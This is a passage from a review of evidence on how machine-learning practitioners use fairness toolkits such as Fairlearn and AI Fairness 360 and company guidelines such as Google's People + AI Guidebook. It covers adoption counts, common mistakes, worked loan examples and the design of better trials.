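Developers used the toolkits almost entirely to measure differences between groups. Only four of the 20 projects ever used a mitigation method, and fewer than 5% of the descriptions developers wrote when they changed toolkit code contained words such as "debias" or "reweight". The researchers suggest that developers avoid mitigation because it changes the model and may make it less accurate, whereas measuring leaves the model unchanged.

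A count of calls does not show how often the toolkits are used, since one call may run every night for two years and another may have run only once. The researchers did not check whether the mitigation methods improved any project's fairness metrics, so even the seven calls do not show that a toolkit made a system fairer.

### Student projects among the 20

Some of the 20 projects look very much like work for a university course, which is a further reason for caution that Cannavale and colleagues do not discuss. Ten of them began and ended between September and December 2024, and seven of those ten stopped on 9 or 10 December, which suggests a deadline. Two have the course number IE7374 in their names, one with "Fall2024" and the other with "MachineLearningOperations".

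The subjects of the projects also suggest student coursework. Five of the ten forecast stock prices, air quality or energy use, none of which involves approving or rejecting people. A developer worried about discrimination would be unlikely to start with these subjects, but a student whose assignment included a bias check would have to run one on whatever project they had chosen.

If all ten are coursework, they belong with the teaching material, and only ten applied projects remain. The best known is KServe, a platform for running machine-learning models, which had more than 4,000 GitHub stars. The other nine had at most one star each. One of them, a credit project with 245 recorded changes between June 2023 and February 2025, is probably the closest to the bank in the earlier examples.

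The student projects may also have distorted the balance between measuring bias and mitigating it. If the assignment asked students to detect bias but not to reduce it, their code would contain many fairness metrics and hardly any mitigation methods, regardless of what professional developers do.

Cannavale and colleagues take their paper's title from the finding that developers add fairness metrics early and then leave them almost unchanged for a median of about 620 days. Mitigation methods lasted a median of 140 days. But KServe is the only listed project with a recorded history as long as 620 days, so the median for metrics is hard to reconcile with the list. The calculation may have included time after developers abandoned a project, when code stays the same because nobody is working on it, not because a team chose to keep a fairness test.

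### What the search could not find

The search could not cover private code, where a bank or a large technology company would normally keep its models. Eight of the 12 practitioners in Deng, Shen and colleagues' study worked at very large companies, and their fairness tests could have run every day without appearing on GitHub.

Cannavale and colleagues also left out Google's What-If Tool, because people mostly use it through a visual interface rather than by calling it from their own programs. Fairness Indicators was not among the seven toolkits either. The zero for TensorFlow Model Remediation is therefore weak evidence of how many people use Google's fairness tools overall.

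The search also missed some public uses. If a developer imported a function under a shorter name, the software did not recognise the call. It also could not detect fairness tests that developers wrote themselves. Some of the 197 repositories that the researchers couldn't classify may have been applied projects. The researchers describe their count as a lower bound, which is right for the number of calls but less clearly right for the number of applied projects, because the probable coursework pushes that number up.

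### Downloads and new versions

Download counts include people who never publish their code, but they measure installations rather than users, and one team can produce many installations. If a team's testing system reinstalls all its software whenever somebody changes the code, 20 changes a day would produce about 600 Fairlearn downloads a month, even if nobody on the team ever looked at a fairness metric.

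Some downloads also happen because another program depends on the toolkit. For example, anyone who wants the mitigation method that AI Fairness 360 takes from Fairlearn has to install both. Many other downloads come from students and researchers, who may account for a large part of the total, judging by the mix of repositories on GitHub.

On balance, download counts probably overstate the number of practitioners who use a toolkit at work, and certainly overstate the number who act on its results. They can occasionally understate use, because a company may download a toolkit once and distribute it to all its engineers from an internal server.

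The date of a toolkit's latest version is evidence of whether it is maintained, not of how many people use it. Fairlearn released a new version in June 2026, so someone still maintains it, which a cautious company would want to know before relying on it. But volunteers can update a package for years even if few people use it, and a stable package doesn't need frequent updates to keep many users.

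### Can anyone estimate the share?

The interviews and the GitHub code search are compatible because they cover different groups. Researchers have mostly interviewed fairness specialists, often at big companies whose code is private. The GitHub search covered public code, much of it written by students and academics. Toolkits could therefore be fairly common among specialists and almost absent from public applied projects.

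Toolkit use among fairness specialists is a poor guide to use among all practitioners. For example, if 500 of 10,000 practitioners specialised in fairness, and two-thirds of them had used a toolkit, as in the study of 12, about 333 specialists would have used one. If 2% of the other 9,500 practitioners had too, the total would be about 523, or 5% of all practitioners. If 20% of the others had, the total would be about 2,233, or 22%, even though use among specialists was the same.

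The answer also depends on who counts as a practitioner. Someone who builds a model to forecast electricity demand may have no use for a fairness toolkit, and including many such people would make adoption look worse than it is. None of these studies provides the most useful figure, which would be the share of teams building models for decisions about people, such as loans or job applications, that run a toolkit before each release.

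A low figure for toolkit use does not necessarily mean that few teams test for fairness. Deng and colleagues describe specialists who built their own testing procedures and others who adapted public toolkits to fit their company's systems. A bank that wrote its own code to compare approval rates would count as a non-user of Fairlearn, although it might test more thoroughly than a student who used Fairlearn once.

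Some people who work on fairness at large companies have used these toolkits in their jobs, and most of the small group that Deng, Shen and colleagues interviewed had done so. The evidence doesn't establish what percentage of practitioners in general have used them. Outside these specialists, it is consistent with a figure of 5% or 20%. Nobody has measured how many practitioners have changed or withdrawn a product because of a toolkit's results.

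## What happens when engineers work with a fairness toolkit?

Engineers who try a fairness toolkit often learn something about fairness and save themselves some coding. But researchers who set them practice tasks have seen them make basic mistakes, some of which can make an unfair model look fair. There is much less evidence on whether the models become fairer.

### The studies and their participants

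In *Towards Fairness in Practice*, Richardson and colleagues (2021) asked 20 practitioners to make critical decisions in a simulated scenario using fairness toolkits. The researchers chose which toolkit results participants reviewed, so the study is mainly about how people interpret results. The toolkits influenced decisions very strongly, but the way they presented fairness results needed much improvement. This influence is useful only if people understand the numbers, and later researchers found that they often did not.

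*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a think-aloud study in which 11 practitioners wrote code and said what they were thinking as they worked. All 11 had encountered fairness problems in their jobs, but none had used a fairness toolkit. Each first spent 30 to 60 minutes building a model to predict students' performance, so that teachers could decide who needed tutoring. The data covered about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools. In a one-hour session, the participants then explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 and tried one of them on their model. The researchers also ran an online survey, in which 56 practitioners completed at least one section.

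*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) compared people with and without toolkit experience. Of the 30 participants, 11 had used Fairlearn, nine had used AI Fairness 360, and ten had no practical experience with fairness methods. Everyone worked on a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The ten newcomers then took a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a similar task about the use of medical services. The researchers supplied ready-made code to save time and analysed what participants said they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. A bachelor's thesis from the same project, *Comparison of the usage of Fairness Toolkits amongst practitioners* (Pandey, 2022), counted which metrics and methods people chose in 29 interviews.

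In *Practitioners and Bias in Machine Learning* (2025), the most recent of the main studies, Cinca, Costanza and Musolesi gave 22 practitioners with little experience of bias a take-home task and exercises, and interviewed them. A conference poster, *Inside Fairness Tools* (2025), is about academic users instead.

These participants were probably more interested in fairness than most engineers. Balayn and colleagues did not pay participants and recruited partly through the toolkits' own chat channels. Of the 41 practitioners who answered the first invitation from Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, only 11 finished the study. Less interested engineers might well make more mistakes, but some of the mistakes may have come from having only half an hour to learn two unfamiliar toolkits. That time pressure was not entirely artificial, since 14 of the 24 people who answered the relevant survey question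 said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem at work.

### Deleting the sensitive attribute

Nine of the 11 participants in the think-aloud study assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute. Seven of them tried to make their model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive columns such as sex or address. None of the seven considered whether the remaining columns might act as proxies.

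To see why this can fail, suppose a bank has 200 past loan applications, 100 from men and 100 from women. Its loan officers approved 80% of the men and 40% of the women, although the women were just as likely to repay. The officers ignored career breaks, which 50 of the women and 10 of the men had taken.

| Applicants | Number | Approved in the past |
|---|---|---|
| Men without a career break | 90 | 72 |
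| Men with a career break | 10 | 8 |
| Women without a career break | 50 | 20 |
| Women with a career break | 50 | 20 |

The bank's team deletes the sex column and trains a model to predict the loan officers' decisions from data that still includes career breaks. The officers had approved 92 of the 140 applicants without a break (66%) and 28 of the 60 with one (47%). If the model approves anyone whose estimated chance of approval is above 50%, it will approve everybody without a break and reject everybody with one. That means approving 90% of the men and 50% of the women, so the gap is still 40 percentage points. The model also penalises career breaks, which the loan officers had ignored.

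With the sex column left in, the same model would have approved every man and rejected every woman. Deleting the column prevented that, but only brought the gap back to its original size.

This mistake looks more like a habit participants brought with them than a result of using the toolkits. They made it while exploring and preparing their data, apparently in most cases before they tried a toolkit, although Deng and colleagues' 2026 review presents it as an example of misusing responsible-AI tools.

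Toolkits do not reliably stop practitioners from dropping sensitive attributes. Pandey describes a newcomer who kept them in the first task but dropped them in the second, after a tutorial on Fairlearn. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues suggested that toolkits display warnings about common pitfalls. That might help a little, but Balayn and colleagues noticed that practitioners did not always heed the warnings Fairlearn already had.

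### Running every metric and picking from the results

In Balayn and colleagues' study, 12 of the 30 participants applied all the fairness metrics in their toolkit without considering what the metrics meant or whether they suited the task. They then declared a model satisfactory if certain metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values. Six of the ten newcomers did this, as did four of the nine participants with some fairness experience and two of the 11 with the most.

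It is sensible to look at more than one metric. The mistake is to choose the ones that count after seeing the results, because a badly flawed model can get perfect scores on several of them. Take the earlier loan model whose gaps cancelled out, which approves 90% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in group A, but 70% and 30% in group B. Half of each group is qualified. The model makes the wrong decision about 10% of group A and 30% of group B, yet a team that ran five common metrics would see this:

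| Metric (group B compared with group A) | Result | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate difference | 0 | 0 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 1 | 1 |
| Average odds difference | 0 | 0 |
| True-positive-rate difference | −0.2 | 0 |
| False-positive-rate difference | +0.2 | 0 |

A team could truthfully report that the model got a perfect score on three of five fairness metrics, but all three scores reflect the same fact, that the groups have equal selection rates. The first two metrics both compare selection rates, and the average odds difference always equals the selection-rate difference when half of each group is qualified.

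The sources differ on whether practitioners in this study picked metrics to deceive. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues says they were "attempting to falsely justify" a model's fairness. The original paper describes arbitrary choices and a lack of reflection, which is a milder charge, although Balayn co-wrote both. The difference matters because better teaching could help an engineer who doesn't understand the metrics, but stopping one who wants a flattering number would take a reviewer, or a metric that the team chose before the test.

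How participants had learned about fairness also seemed to matter. About half of those who had learned the metrics mainly through code looked at all of them without reflecting on what they meant. The ten participants who had spent more time with researchers or interdisciplinary teams all judged their choices by the model's intended use. This suggests that engineers learn something from talking to other people that they don't learn from a software library, though it may also be that more careful engineers seek out such conversations.

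### Confusing metrics that answer different questions

Practitioners who wanted to use toolkits often did not understand crucial differences between metrics such as disparate impact and equal opportunity. Only equal opportunity takes account of who qualified for the favourable outcome. Deng and colleagues cite four interview studies from 2021 to 2025 that found this confusion, including those by Richardson and colleagues and Cinca and colleagues.

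The hospital task shows how much this can matter. Suppose 30 of 100 older patients and 10 of 100 younger patients will return within a month, and the hospital offers extra care to everyone the model flags. A model that flags 15 patients in each group has a perfect selection-rate ratio. But it can find at most 15 of the 30 older patients who will return, while it could find all 10 of the younger ones. For this purpose, the hospital needs to know what share of the returning patients the model finds in each group.

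The experienced users of AI Fairness 360 did not do especially well on this point. Four of the nine told Pandey and the other interviewers that they would use the toolkit's metrics. All four named statistical parity difference, and three added disparate impact, which compares the same two selection rates. Only one also named metrics that depend on which patients returned.

Experienced Fairlearn users made a better choice on the whole. Six of ten would use its metrics, and four of those six chose a set that included true-positive and false-positive rates, possibly because Fairlearn makes it easy to break ordinary error rates down by group. But the samples of users are tiny, and the Fairlearn users may simply have known more. Balayn and colleagues found no notable difference in how users of the two toolkits thought about harm.

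The terminology also confused newcomers. One newcomer to AI Fairness 360 planned to use demographic parity and statistical parity difference as separate tests, but the second is a measure of the first. Some newcomers took "bias" to mean any statistical distortion, such as noise from a particular blood-pressure machine, with no connection to groups of people. This supports the decision by Fairlearn's maintainers to avoid the word in their guide.

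### Changing the task to fit the toolkit

Seven of the 11 participants in the think-aloud study first set out to predict a number, such as a student's grade. Five of those seven switched to sorting people into categories once they realised that both toolkits gave more support for that. One also switched to the type of model used in Fairlearn's example notebook, because that made the example easier to follow. Only two of the 11 objected to letting the software shape the problem.

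Predicting pass or fail instead of a grade may be enough if a school only has to decide whether each student gets tutoring. But if the school has ten tutoring places and the model predicts that 30 students will fail, predicted grades would help teachers find the ten who are furthest behind, while a "fail" prediction treats all 30 alike. Participants let the toolkit determine which kind of prediction to make, when they should have based that choice on the school's needs.

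Most participants also copied code directly from tutorials and documentation. This is common and usually a good way to learn a new library, but a fairness example also contains someone else's choice of groups and metric. A bank that copied a hospital example might test for equal true-positive rates between men and women without having decided that it needed this comparison. Only one of the 11 participants tried to reason through the implications of choosing a particular metric or sensitive attribute.

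### What the toolkits did well

The newcomers in Balayn and colleagues' study did not naturally think about fairness before the tutorial. Afterwards they discussed how their model's outputs might be unfair, weighed fairness metrics against each other and against accuracy, and began to think about mitigation, though sometimes superficially. One said they had learned from the toolkit that "there's bias everywhere", and not only in the data.

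The improvement is real, but the toolkit may not have caused all of it. The newcomers had already spent a good deal of time answering questions about harm, and no comparison group did both tasks without a tutorial. Several participants said the conversation had helped them more than the toolkit. Three people with long experience in machine learning but none in fairness compared results across groups without a toolkit prompting them.

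The improvement was also fairly limited. Pandey reports that only three of the ten newcomers clearly changed which harms they noticed, or how they handled them, after the tutorial. Balayn and colleagues saw no sign that toolkits helped or hindered people's thinking about harms beyond unfair outcomes, such as the harm from a system whose purpose is itself harmful. More than half of the experienced practitioners nevertheless worried that toolkits narrow people's thinking. The mistakes described above lend this worry some support, but the study did not measure whether toolkits have this effect.

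Many practitioners want to learn about fairness from toolkits. In the survey by Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 32 of 39 respondents said they would explore one to learn fairness concepts and terms. Two of the people the researchers observed liked AI Fairness 360 for its references and its broad view of the research, and one of them said there was little else to learn from at work. A toolkit that people mainly read could be useful even if they never run it on a product.

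Toolkits also save work. Eight of the 11 participants in the think-aloud study noticed that Fairlearn resembles scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and expected this to make Fairlearn easier to add to their existing code. People who already used toolkits told Balayn and colleagues that they used them mainly to work faster and to explain fairness to coworkers. One experienced Fairlearn user, who often works with non-profit organisations, tries its mitigation methods first and moves on to something else if they fail.

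Charts were particularly useful for these explanations. Six of the 11 think-aloud participants praised a Fairlearn dashboard that displayed results visually. One had felt uneasy about not seeing what the software did to the data, and relaxed on seeing the dashboard. Others thought it would help convince managers. By the time the paper came out, the Fairlearn team had stopped developing the dashboard.

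### Do the models become fairer?

A toolkit can make a lending model fairer only if its mitigation method works on the bank's data and an engineer chooses a suitable metric and applies the method correctly. The improvement also has to last when new applicants arrive. Researchers have mostly tested the methods without studying how engineers use them.

Those tests are moderately encouraging, as the comparison by Agarwal and colleagues showed, but a method that works on one dataset may not work on another. In *Fairness on a budget, across the board*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2025) compared how much various practices improved fairness with how much they reduced performance, and found that the results depended on the dataset and the configuration. An engineer therefore cannot pick the top-ranked method from a published comparison and expect the same result. The study covered fairness-aware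 practices in general, not only the mitigation methods found in toolkits.

Bias-mitigation methods would be hard to rank. Researchers have proposed hundreds of them, according to *BiMi Sheets*, and they differ in how they define fairness, what data they accept and which kinds of model they work with. A method designed to equalise selection rates will naturally look poor in a test of true-positive rates. *FAIR CARE* (2025) therefore compares methods across several datasets, models, fairness metrics and measures of performance.

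The outcome is even less certain when engineers are involved. Participants in the study by Cinca and colleagues used mitigation methods on two datasets. The methods helped them identify biases, but they could not remove the biases completely, which they blamed on models that reduce complicated processes to a few variables. They also had trouble balancing fairness with performance, and sometimes relied on their own views instead of the metrics. A smaller bias is still an improvement, so these results don't show that the methods failed. But measuring how much the methods helped would require a comparison with engineers who didn't have them.

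Cinca and colleagues suggest making the balance easier with a single score, based on the harmonic mean of accuracy and fairness:

score = 2 × accuracy × fairness ÷ (accuracy + fairness)

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a very accurate but very unfair model cannot get a high score. The drawback is that the formula fixes the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Suppose a bank measures fairness by the selection-rate ratio. A model with an accuracy of 0.90 and a ratio of 0.60 scores 0.72, and so does a model with 0.72 on both. The second model makes nearly three times as many mistakes, and a bank might have good reasons to prefer either. The team would still have to choose the fairness metric, which is where many participants went wrong. The researchers' other proposal, tools that draw attention to the assumptions behind a metric, seems more promising.

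Some engineers avoid mitigation methods altogether. In Pandey's interviews, 17 of 29 participants said they would use a toolkit's metrics and 14 said they would use its mitigation methods. The difference is much larger in public code, where developers hardly ever use mitigation, so some of the 14 might not use it at work.

Practitioners often had good reasons for refusing to use mitigation algorithms. One expert preferred a thorough assessment to "blindly optimizing for something". Another, who was willing to use Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, warned that thresholds tuned on training data could give strange results on real cases and would need recalibrating. An engineer who measures a fairness gap and then looks for better data instead of applying an algorithm may be using the toolkit very well, but a study that counted only mitigation would miss this.

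Few studies directly test whether fairness toolkits work. The 2024 scoping study by Berman, Goyal and Madaio found the same for responsible-AI tools in general. A 2026 review by Deng and colleagues includes only two controlled experiments, and these may not concern fairness toolkits, because the review also covers privacy, transparency and other subjects. The review left out studies with no industry practitioners, so it would not include an experiment on students. Direct tests are probably rare partly because they take more work than usability studies. A researcher can learn a lot about a toolkit's usability by watching someone use it for an hour, but testing its effect requires a comparison group and a way to judge the finished models.

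### What a convincing trial would measure

A good first trial would give engineers the same modelling task and randomly assign them to work with or without a toolkit. A third group would have an hour's discussion about fairness instead of a toolkit, because the newcomers in Balayn and colleagues' study found the conversation so helpful. If the discussion group did as well as the toolkit group, companies might do better to spend their money on training.

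The data should be partly artificial, so that the researchers know which rejected applicants would have repaid. They could also add a bias to the past decisions and include a proxy such as career breaks, then check how many participants found each.

The researchers should judge the finished models on new data, using metrics they chose in advance so that participants could not pick flattering ones. They should report each group's error rates as well as the gap between groups, because a team can close a gap by treating the better-served group worse. They could also include a disadvantaged group that the instructions don't mention, such as immigrants, to see whether any participants look for it. If the data were too poor to support a fair model, a participant who advised the bank not to release one should get full marks.

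Such a trial would need far more people than the existing studies. Suppose 60% of engineers without a toolkit delete the sensitive attribute and do nothing else, and a toolkit with a good tutorial cuts this to 30%. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the toolkit cut the share only to 45%, they would need about 170 in each group. Balayn and colleagues had five newcomers for each toolkit. They recommend larger quantitative studies but warn that personal factors, such as an engineer's background and attitudes, are hard to measure and affect one another.

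Such a trial would not show what happens in a company. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues note that they studied individuals, whereas fairness work in practice involves whole teams, and they call for long-term research inside workplaces. A large company could run a second trial by introducing a toolkit to its teams in random order. For a year or so, an independent group would apply the same fairness test to every model the teams released and compare teams that had the toolkit with those still waiting for it. The group would also record how often a test result led a team to change, delay or withdraw a model.

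This would be difficult to arrange. The company would need data on its customers' sensitive attributes, and its lawyers might not welcome a precise record of every gap. Engineers also change teams and share code, so some of the waiting teams would pick up the toolkit early, which would make its effect look smaller than it is. Comparing models before and after a toolkit arrives would be much cheaper. But companies often introduce toolkits at the same time as new rules, new staff or better data, so researchers could not tell which of these had made the difference.

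## Do product teams consult the written guidelines and checklists?

Some designers and product managers consult the guidelines and checklists, mostly to learn about AI and to persuade colleagues. Nobody has established how common this is, because researchers have mainly interviewed people who already used a guideline or asked people how they would use one. There is less evidence about engineers, and very little evidence that a guideline has led a team to make a model fairer.

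### Google's People + AI Guidebook

*Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) has the most detailed evidence about a company guideline in use. It reports interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with 31 people, 16 of them at Google, on 23 product teams at 14 organisations. Participants described a recent project in which they had applied Google's guidebook, and some shared worksheets, slides and other material they had made with it. Their products included software for medical diagnosis, fraud detection and résumé screening.

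The study recruited only people who had experience with the guidebook, and all 31 had applied it in some way. It therefore can't show how many practitioners use the guidebook. It is much better evidence of how they use it, although the researchers acknowledge that participants may have been unusually motivated. Google funded the study, and two of the five researchers had helped write industry guidelines, though neither conducted interviews.

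The participants were 16 designers, eight design managers, four user researchers and three product managers. Yildirim and colleagues also looked for engineers and data scientists but recruited none, although some participants said that colleagues in those jobs used Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019). The lack of engineers in the sample is weak evidence that engineers ignore the guidebook, because it is addressed to designers and product managers.

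Many participants used Google's guidebook to teach themselves or others. Seven who had never worked with AI taught themselves from it. One participant gave a talk based on it to 60 to 80 designers and product managers, and a few used its chapters as the outline for an internal course. Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own design resources and used the guidebook as a benchmark. Some practitioners may therefore follow Google's advice without having opened the guidebook.

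Seven participants cited it to win arguments. A product manager said that without shared principles, a disagreement about a feature comes down to personal preference. All four user researchers cited it as they would academic literature. One did so because data scientists had asked whether the findings of a small interview study applied more widely.

Participants also used the guidebook to look for problems a team had overlooked. On one medical-diagnosis team, a designer asked colleagues to separately fill in a worksheet on who would use the product, for what, and what they would gain. The answers differed, so the team had to discuss them. Other participants went through a user's experience step by step to find where the system might make an error or lose the user's trust. Even so, most participants discovered their products' problems only during testing or after launch, when changes are expensive.

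Participants made the least use of the chapter on collecting and evaluating data, which contains most of the guidebook's fairness advice. The few who referred to it worked on machine translation, speech recognition and résumé screening, and all raised problems of bias. Most of the others said they had no use for it because they worked with models that had already been trained. Of the 20 participants who were not managers, only three had helped collect the initial training data.

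The guidebook was also little help in deciding what to use AI for. One participant said it was good for diagnosing problems in an existing design, but not for envisioning a new one. Another often could not ask whether a product needed machine learning at all, because projects arrived "pre-baked" with it. Some participants made their own lists of what AI can do, with examples, to fill this gap.

Many participants found the examples too general. A designer working on medical images wanted examples from medical imaging, not just from medicine. Six had trouble measuring whether following the advice had improved their product, and one wanted to know what other teams considered "good enough" to launch. Seven described difficulty reducing bias. Yildirim and colleagues concluded that practitioners lacked the vocabulary to describe fairness problems and needed more specific guidance on how these problems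 arise in particular products.

### The fairness checklist and the risk of box-ticking

The practitioners who helped design Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist warned early on that teams might complete it without thinking. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes 14 interviews followed by 27 workshops. Workshop participants marked the items they wanted to change and those that would be especially easy or difficult.

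One participant recalled that people who completed software security checklists had wrongly assumed their software was secure. Another warned that an item with a numerical target would be easy to "game". The researchers therefore left out thresholds and used words such as "scrutinize" to start a discussion.

They also drew a lesson from aviation, where aircraft manufacturers wrote checklists that airlines seldom adapted to their own procedures. Pilots who thought some items were redundant skipped or combined them, and so missed critical actions. This is a good argument for letting teams change a checklist, but if an item is open-ended enough for a team to change, somebody has to interpret it before anyone can act on it.

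*Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined this extra work. The researchers interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each. Participants thought aloud while adapting the checklist to their own projects, and sketched how their teams would adapt it. Only three had used this checklist before, so most were describing what they expected to happen. The researchers did not observe any teams at work, and three of the four researchers had designed the checklist.

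One item asks a team to consider whom the system will give power to or take power from. A participant who worked on policy and risk loved the question, but expected colleagues to respond, "Well, what do I do about that?" Before anyone can act on such an item, someone has to turn it into tasks, assign them and decide which are urgent. For the bank's loan model, this might go as follows:

1. The product manager asks who makes the decision now and who will make it after launch. At present, an applicant can explain a career break to a loan officer, but the model will not listen to explanations.
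2. The team rewrites the item as a question about its own product: "Which applicants will lose the chance to explain their circumstances?"
3. A data scientist compares rejection rates for men and women with and without career breaks. A designer adds a way for rejected applicants to ask for a human review.
4. The team sets dates for both tasks and decides who will judge whether the results are good enough.

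Approving the completed work could be the hardest step, as most participants thought nobody in their organisation knew enough about responsible AI to do it. Nearly all were also somewhat unsure who was responsible for adapting the checklist or for deciding what to do once an item was complete.

The rewritten item is easier to act on but narrower. The original could have led someone to ask whether the bank should hand these decisions to a model at all, while the new tasks are based on the premise that it will. If another team copies the rewritten version, that broader question may be lost. Madaio and colleagues mention a similar case in which a team adapted a form for describing datasets to one dataset, then reused it for another that seemed similar. The adapted form lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset.

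Rewriting a checklist can also be useful in itself, because it makes people talk about fairness before they build anything. One participant had gone through a different checklist, Deon, with colleagues at the start of a project. If someone later asked why a model included race or gender, the team could point to that conversation, where they had agreed that they needed the data to measure unequal effects. A similar conversation might have helped the engineers in the think-aloud study who deleted the sex column. The same participant feared that if a compliance officer required the checklist for every project, people would complete it as "busywork".

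Practitioners in another study had already done this kind of rewriting at work. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023) describes a product manager at a technology company with more than 25,000 employees who annotated the company's fairness guidelines with examples and questions. One question was what a guideline meant for the team's sentiment-analysis product, which judges the feelings expressed in a text. Designers and product managers did this to help the whole team understand how a model might treat users unfairly. This is better evidence of use than a sketch of what a team might do, though it comes from only a few people who chose to make the effort.

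### Microsoft's Human-AI guidelines

Microsoft did more than its competitors to test its *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* before publishing them. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020), its researchers reduced 168 candidate recommendations to 18, then ran a study with practitioners to check that these were clear and applicable. In that study, 49 design practitioners tested the guidelines against 20 popular AI products. Google and Apple did not explain how they had developed and evaluated their guidelines.

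This showed that designers could understand the guidelines and apply them to finished products, including those from other companies, but not that a team would build a different product after reading them. Checking a finished voice assistant for stereotypes is much easier than changing one close to its release date.

There is little evidence of what happened after Microsoft published its guidelines. Its current page for them advises teams to go through a workbook together, choosing which guidelines to apply and how, and offers a library of examples, but it doesn't show what teams actually do. Yildirim and colleagues provide a little independent evidence. Some of their participants had compared several sources when writing their own companies' guidelines, and the researchers list Microsoft's, Apple's and IBM's among the industry texts of this kind. Like Google's guidebook, Microsoft's guidelines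 may have more influence than their readership suggests, through other companies' internal documents.

### Which frameworks practitioners know

Surveys can reach people who have never used a guideline. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) reports a survey of 414 people in 43 countries, conducted in August and September 2024. The survey covered nine ethical principles and eight government initiatives, including the European Union's AI Act and the risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency. It did not cover Google's, Microsoft's or IBM's guidelines.

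Of the 414 respondents, 307 had experience developing AI. Of these, 92% were at least somewhat familiar with data protection and privacy, and 89% with transparency. Familiarity with the government initiatives was much lower, between 58% and 62%. Many practitioners therefore recognise a principle such as transparency without knowing the official documents that explain how to apply it.

The experienced respondents differed by role and region:

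| Group | Ethical principles | Government initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Most familiar with all | Most familiar with all |
| Quality-assurance staff | Similar to developers | Among the least familiar |
| Security and privacy experts | Least familiar with most, but not with privacy | Among the least familiar |
| North Americans | More familiar than Europeans, except with privacy, where they were level | Most familiar with all except the EU's AI Act |
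| Europeans | Least familiar with all except privacy | Most familiar with the EU's AI Act |

The right-hand column is more reliable. After a strict correction for the number of tests, the differences by role and region remained statistically significant for the government initiatives, but neither remained significant for the principles. A person's role explained only about 3% of the variation in familiarity with the principles.

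The low European scores are also hard to reconcile with Deng and colleagues' finding that awareness of responsible AI was consistently higher among European practitioners, who often mentioned EU law. Baldwin and colleagues asked people to rate their own familiarity and did not test it, so the survey may partly measure confidence. Someone who has had to apply a complicated law may rate their familiarity lower than someone who has only read the headlines.

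Even when managers are familiar with the guidelines, the people who build the models may not be. Of the managers who answered a question about their company's actions, 60% said it was implementing ethics guidelines for AI. Yet when developers and data scientists chose what would help them apply AI ethics, their most common answer, at 60%, was access to ethical guidelines and best practices. Since many guidelines are freely available, this suggests that developers have trouble finding them or find them too vague to use, though some may have picked the option that sounded most responsible.

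Two other surveys from 2024, cited by Deng and colleagues, found broad agreement among practitioners that their companies had responsible-AI policies and guidelines. The interviews in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) suggest that consulting such documents may be much less common. The paper lists written or recorded material among the tools and resources of only four of its 26 participants. This category includes company databases, logs and ordinary product requirements as well as ethics and regulatory documents, so even fewer may have consulted a fairness guideline. However, interviewees do not always remember every document they have used.

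### Does reading a guideline change decisions?

The best-known experiment on this question found no effect, although it tested a professional code of ethics rather than a company guideline. In 2018, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short descriptions of ethical problems in software work. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). These participants' decisions did not differ detectably from those of a control group.

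The result is a good reason to doubt that circulating a statement of values will change much. Google's AI principles are about as general as the ACM's code, so they might well do no better. But the experiment is weaker evidence about a worksheet or checklist that a team works through together over several weeks, because the participants answered alone, about invented cases, and many may already have known what the code would recommend. A guideline could still help by raising a question nobody had thought of, such as which groups are missing from the test data.

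Later research has not settled whether product teams consult the guidelines, partly because controlled experiments on responsible AI are rare. Yildirim and colleagues mention research that used surveys to test whether following human-AI guidelines improves users' experience. Such research helps evaluate the guidelines, but it doesn't show whether designers follow them.

Other studies rely on self-reports. Constantinides and colleagues put 22 responsible-AI guidelines into an interactive tool, and 14 researchers, engineers, designers and managers at a large technology company tried it. The participants said it encouraged them to reflect on ethical questions early in development. Such reflection may well be a first step towards different decisions, but the researchers did not compare the participants' projects with those of colleagues who had not used the tool.

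Baldwin and colleagues found that respondents who were more familiar with the government initiatives considered ethics more often in their work. Each additional point of familiarity on a five-point scale was associated with an increase of about a third of a point on the scale for considering ethics. The researchers concluded that knowledge of these initiatives "drives ethical practice", but a one-time survey cannot show causation. Practitioners whose jobs already involve ethics have more reason to read the AI Act, and people inclined to give flattering answers will do so on both questions.

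Even required ethics statements can be empty. One AI researcher in the same survey, asked what went into the ethics section of a research paper, replied, "Honestly I lie", and admitted to repeating the same two sentences about the work posing no risk. This is one anonymous answer about academic papers, not products, but it is what the practitioners who helped design the fairness checklist were worried about.

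The interviews about Google's guidebook are still the most direct evidence that a guideline can change a product. Most participants recalled using its advice to influence a product decision. They mainly described changes to what users see and can do, such as explanations, feedback options, and controls. They did not describe retraining or withdrawing a model because it treated one group worse than another.

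Even for these smaller changes, the guidebook was not always enough to persuade a team. One user researcher wanted to add explanations to a product, an idea that may have come from the guidebook, and the team asked whether the first version needed them. The designers made their case with evidence about their own product, sketching several versions and testing them with users.

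## What decides whether a team uses these materials?

Whether a team uses a guideline or toolkit depends heavily on whether someone with authority over its schedule allows time for it. Practitioners who skip fairness tests often blame a lack of time, data or support from managers. Executives say the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge, and that a lack of executive support matters much less.

### Time and incentives

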